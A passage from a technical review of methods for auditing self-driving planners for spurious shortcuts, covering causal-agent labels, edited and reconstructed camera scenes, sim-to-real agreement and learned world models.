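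The method also reduced forecast error on other data. For basketball players, the error fell from 0.562 to 0.544 m. On JRDB, a dataset for robots that move among people, a different model's error fell from 0.379 to 0.342 m, although the improvement shrank to 0.008 m when only the best of five forecasts counted.

None of these tests involved vehicles or planning, and they don't show why the forecasts improved. AutoBots may have learned which neighbours matter, or the extra task may just have kept it from overfitting a small dataset. Rahimi and colleagues could measure causal error only in simulation, because the true effect of each neighbour in a real recording is unknown. Repeating the training with the effect sizes shuffled among the neighbours would help to distinguish the two explanations.

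The experiment supports synthetic training more than synthetic audits. A developer who trains with simulated labels can measure the forecast error on real data and drop the labels if they don't help, but there is no comparable way to check whether PCR's flags on a real planner are correct.

### Shortcuts that SpurGen does not contain

A planner may respond slightly to many irrelevant objects instead of strongly to one. If each of ten parked bicycles has 0.3 times the influence of the strongest agent in the scene, PCR flags none of them, although together they might shift the plan three times as far as that agent does. The SparseDrive results suggest these joint effects are worth testing. Deleting all the low-prior agents in a frame at once changed the plan by 0.113 on average, which is more than twice the effect of one causal agent if the scales are the same. After the agents flagged by PCR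 were masked, deleting the remaining low-prior agents still changed the plan by 0.104, so the flagged agents accounted for little of the group's effect. Part of the change may be a reaction to an unnaturally empty street, as in the tests that deleted all non-causal agents from Waymo recordings.

Shortcuts can also depend on the ego vehicle's history. Suppose a planner starts to brake because of a mailbox and then keeps braking because it was already braking. In a later frame, deleting the mailbox from the input changes nothing, so an audit of that frame would find no shortcut. Guo and colleagues reset SparseDrive's memory before each frame to make their audit repeatable, which also removed any shortcut that depended on that memory.

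*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* measured how much a single-camera planner's internal features depend on the image, the route command and the vehicle's motion history. The researchers gave the planner 9,000 images, each combined with three route commands and two motion histories. The image alone explained 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs explained another 18.5%. The command and history explained the remaining two thirds without the image. These shares depend on how different the two chosen histories were, and a planner has good reasons to use its speed and route. Still, an audit that only deletes objects does not test how the planner depends on the command and history.

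A camera-based planner may also respond to cues that aren't objects, such as glare, a wet road surface or the colour of the light. SpurGen has no images, so it can't include such cues. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SparseWAM*, edited real camera images and measured how far each edit shifted the internal representations of several image encoders (networks that turn an image into numbers). In DINOv2, a widely used general encoder, removing the car ahead or adding a pedestrian shifted the representation by 0.30 of its length on average. Turning day into night or adding rain shifted it by 0.69. In an encoder they trained for planning, the car and pedestrian edits shifted the representation more (0.74), but the night and rain edits still shifted it by 0.52.

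Much of the difference in DINOv2 may arise because night and rain alter the whole image, while removing a car alters only part of it. Yang and colleagues also measured the representation, not the plan. A shift of 0.52 might not affect the driving, or it might make the planner slow down in the dark, which could be sensible.

### Removing agents from real images

Edited photographs are a compromise between synthetic scenes and untouched recordings, because the setting is real and the researcher knows what changed. Panda and colleagues replaced single objects with realistic background, because a black box or a blurred patch might itself affect the model. Yang and colleagues had two people check that each edit was complete, left the road and the other agents unchanged, and had no visible flaws. The checkers rejected only 1.82% of the first attempts.

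A network may detect traces of editing that people overlook. Researchers could measure this effect by having the image editor repaint an empty patch of road and checking how much the plan changes. Edited images also lack relevance labels, so researchers still have to judge whether the removed object mattered. And a single image shows only one moment, so it can't show how the planner's needless braking would affect the cars behind.

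Reconstructed scenes allow longer tests. Researchers fit a three-dimensional model to camera images from a real drive, often with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs of colour. They can then render the scene from new positions. If the model represents moving agents separately from the background, researchers can delete one from every frame and every camera at once.

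*SIMSplat* (2025) lets a user do this with a written command, such as a request to remove all crossing pedestrians, and then adjusts the paths of the surrounding agents to suit the edited scene. This is the nearest thing to replaying a real street scene without one of its agents. The adjusted paths are predictions, though, so an error in the traffic model could make an agent look more or less important than it was.

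The images can also be wrong. *FlowSim* (2026) points out that once the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path, the simulator has to generate views that no camera recorded. The paper adds that a rendered image should produce the same internal representation in the planner as real sensor data would, which is a stricter requirement than looking realistic to people.

### How closely do simulated and real results agree?

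Some groups have run the same planner on real images and on rendered copies of them. Cao and colleagues did this with a camera-based planner trained only on real data. On the rendered images, the accuracy score for its map of the road and vehicles fell from 46.0 to 37.6, but its planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. When they moved the viewpoint away from the human driver's path, the planning score dropped to 44.2, while the map score barely changed (36.9). They attribute this drop in planning to the planner's difficulty with unfamiliar positions, not to the rendering. *RealEngine* (2025), which introduced the simulator of that name, reports a gap of about 1% between planning scores on real and simulated sensor data.

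These small gaps are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that a planner responds to each rendered agent as it would to a real one. *RealEngine* used *NAVSIM* scores, and Löwens and colleagues showed that a planner can do well on *NAVSIM* without seeing the current traffic. An average can also hide opposite changes in individual plans. For a removal test, researchers would need to compare the plans frame by frame and check that removing an agent shifts the plan similarly in edited photographs and in the reconstruction.

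Two other projects compared simulation with actual drives. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) ran the same onboard software on real roads and in a reconstruction, and measured how far the virtual vehicle drifted from the real one. Rendered sensor data caused little more drift than feeding in what the real car had perceived. *Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilt a real city drive in CARLA. Its method brought a camera-based model's behaviour closer to the real drive than a purely simulated baseline did, but the paper tested only one scenario.

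Agreement with another simulator is easier to measure than agreement with real driving, but it is weaker evidence that results carry over. The strong correlation that Cao and colleagues found across 83 planners was with nuPlan, a simulator that gives planners perfect perception. They state that they have not shown a correlation with performance on real roads.

### Can a learned world model replace the missing run?

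A world model, a network that learns from recordings to predict how a scene will continue, could supply the reactive traffic that edited photographs lack. *CausalDrive* (Yan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that generates front-camera video at about 12 frames per second. The model is given a starting image, the ego vehicle's path and a short description of the traffic. Because it doesn't receive other vehicles' future positions, it has to predict how they react.

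When the ego vehicle cut in aggressively, the generated neighbours slowed down in 82% of cases. Neighbours never slowed down in replayed recordings, where they follow fixed paths. But the 82% was measured with the description "Polite", which made yielding more likely. The result shows that the model can generate yielding traffic, but it doesn't measure how often real drivers would yield. Yan and colleagues also trained a planner inside the model, and the planner's *NAVSIM* score rose from 88.1 to 90.7. Like the EPFL result, this is evidence that simulated experience can improve a model's scores on real recordings.

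The description applies to the whole scene, so a user can't use it to delete one particular car. A researcher could paint the car out of the first image and generate a new video, but the model starts each video from random noise, so the two versions might differ for that reason alone. Generating many pairs of videos, with the same noise within each pair, would reduce the problem.

A harder problem is that the world model learns from the same kind of recordings as the planner. If mailboxes usually stand beside crossings in those recordings, the model may generate fewer pedestrians when the mailbox is removed. The planner would then have a good reason to drive faster in the edited scene, and the mailbox would seem like a real cause of braking.
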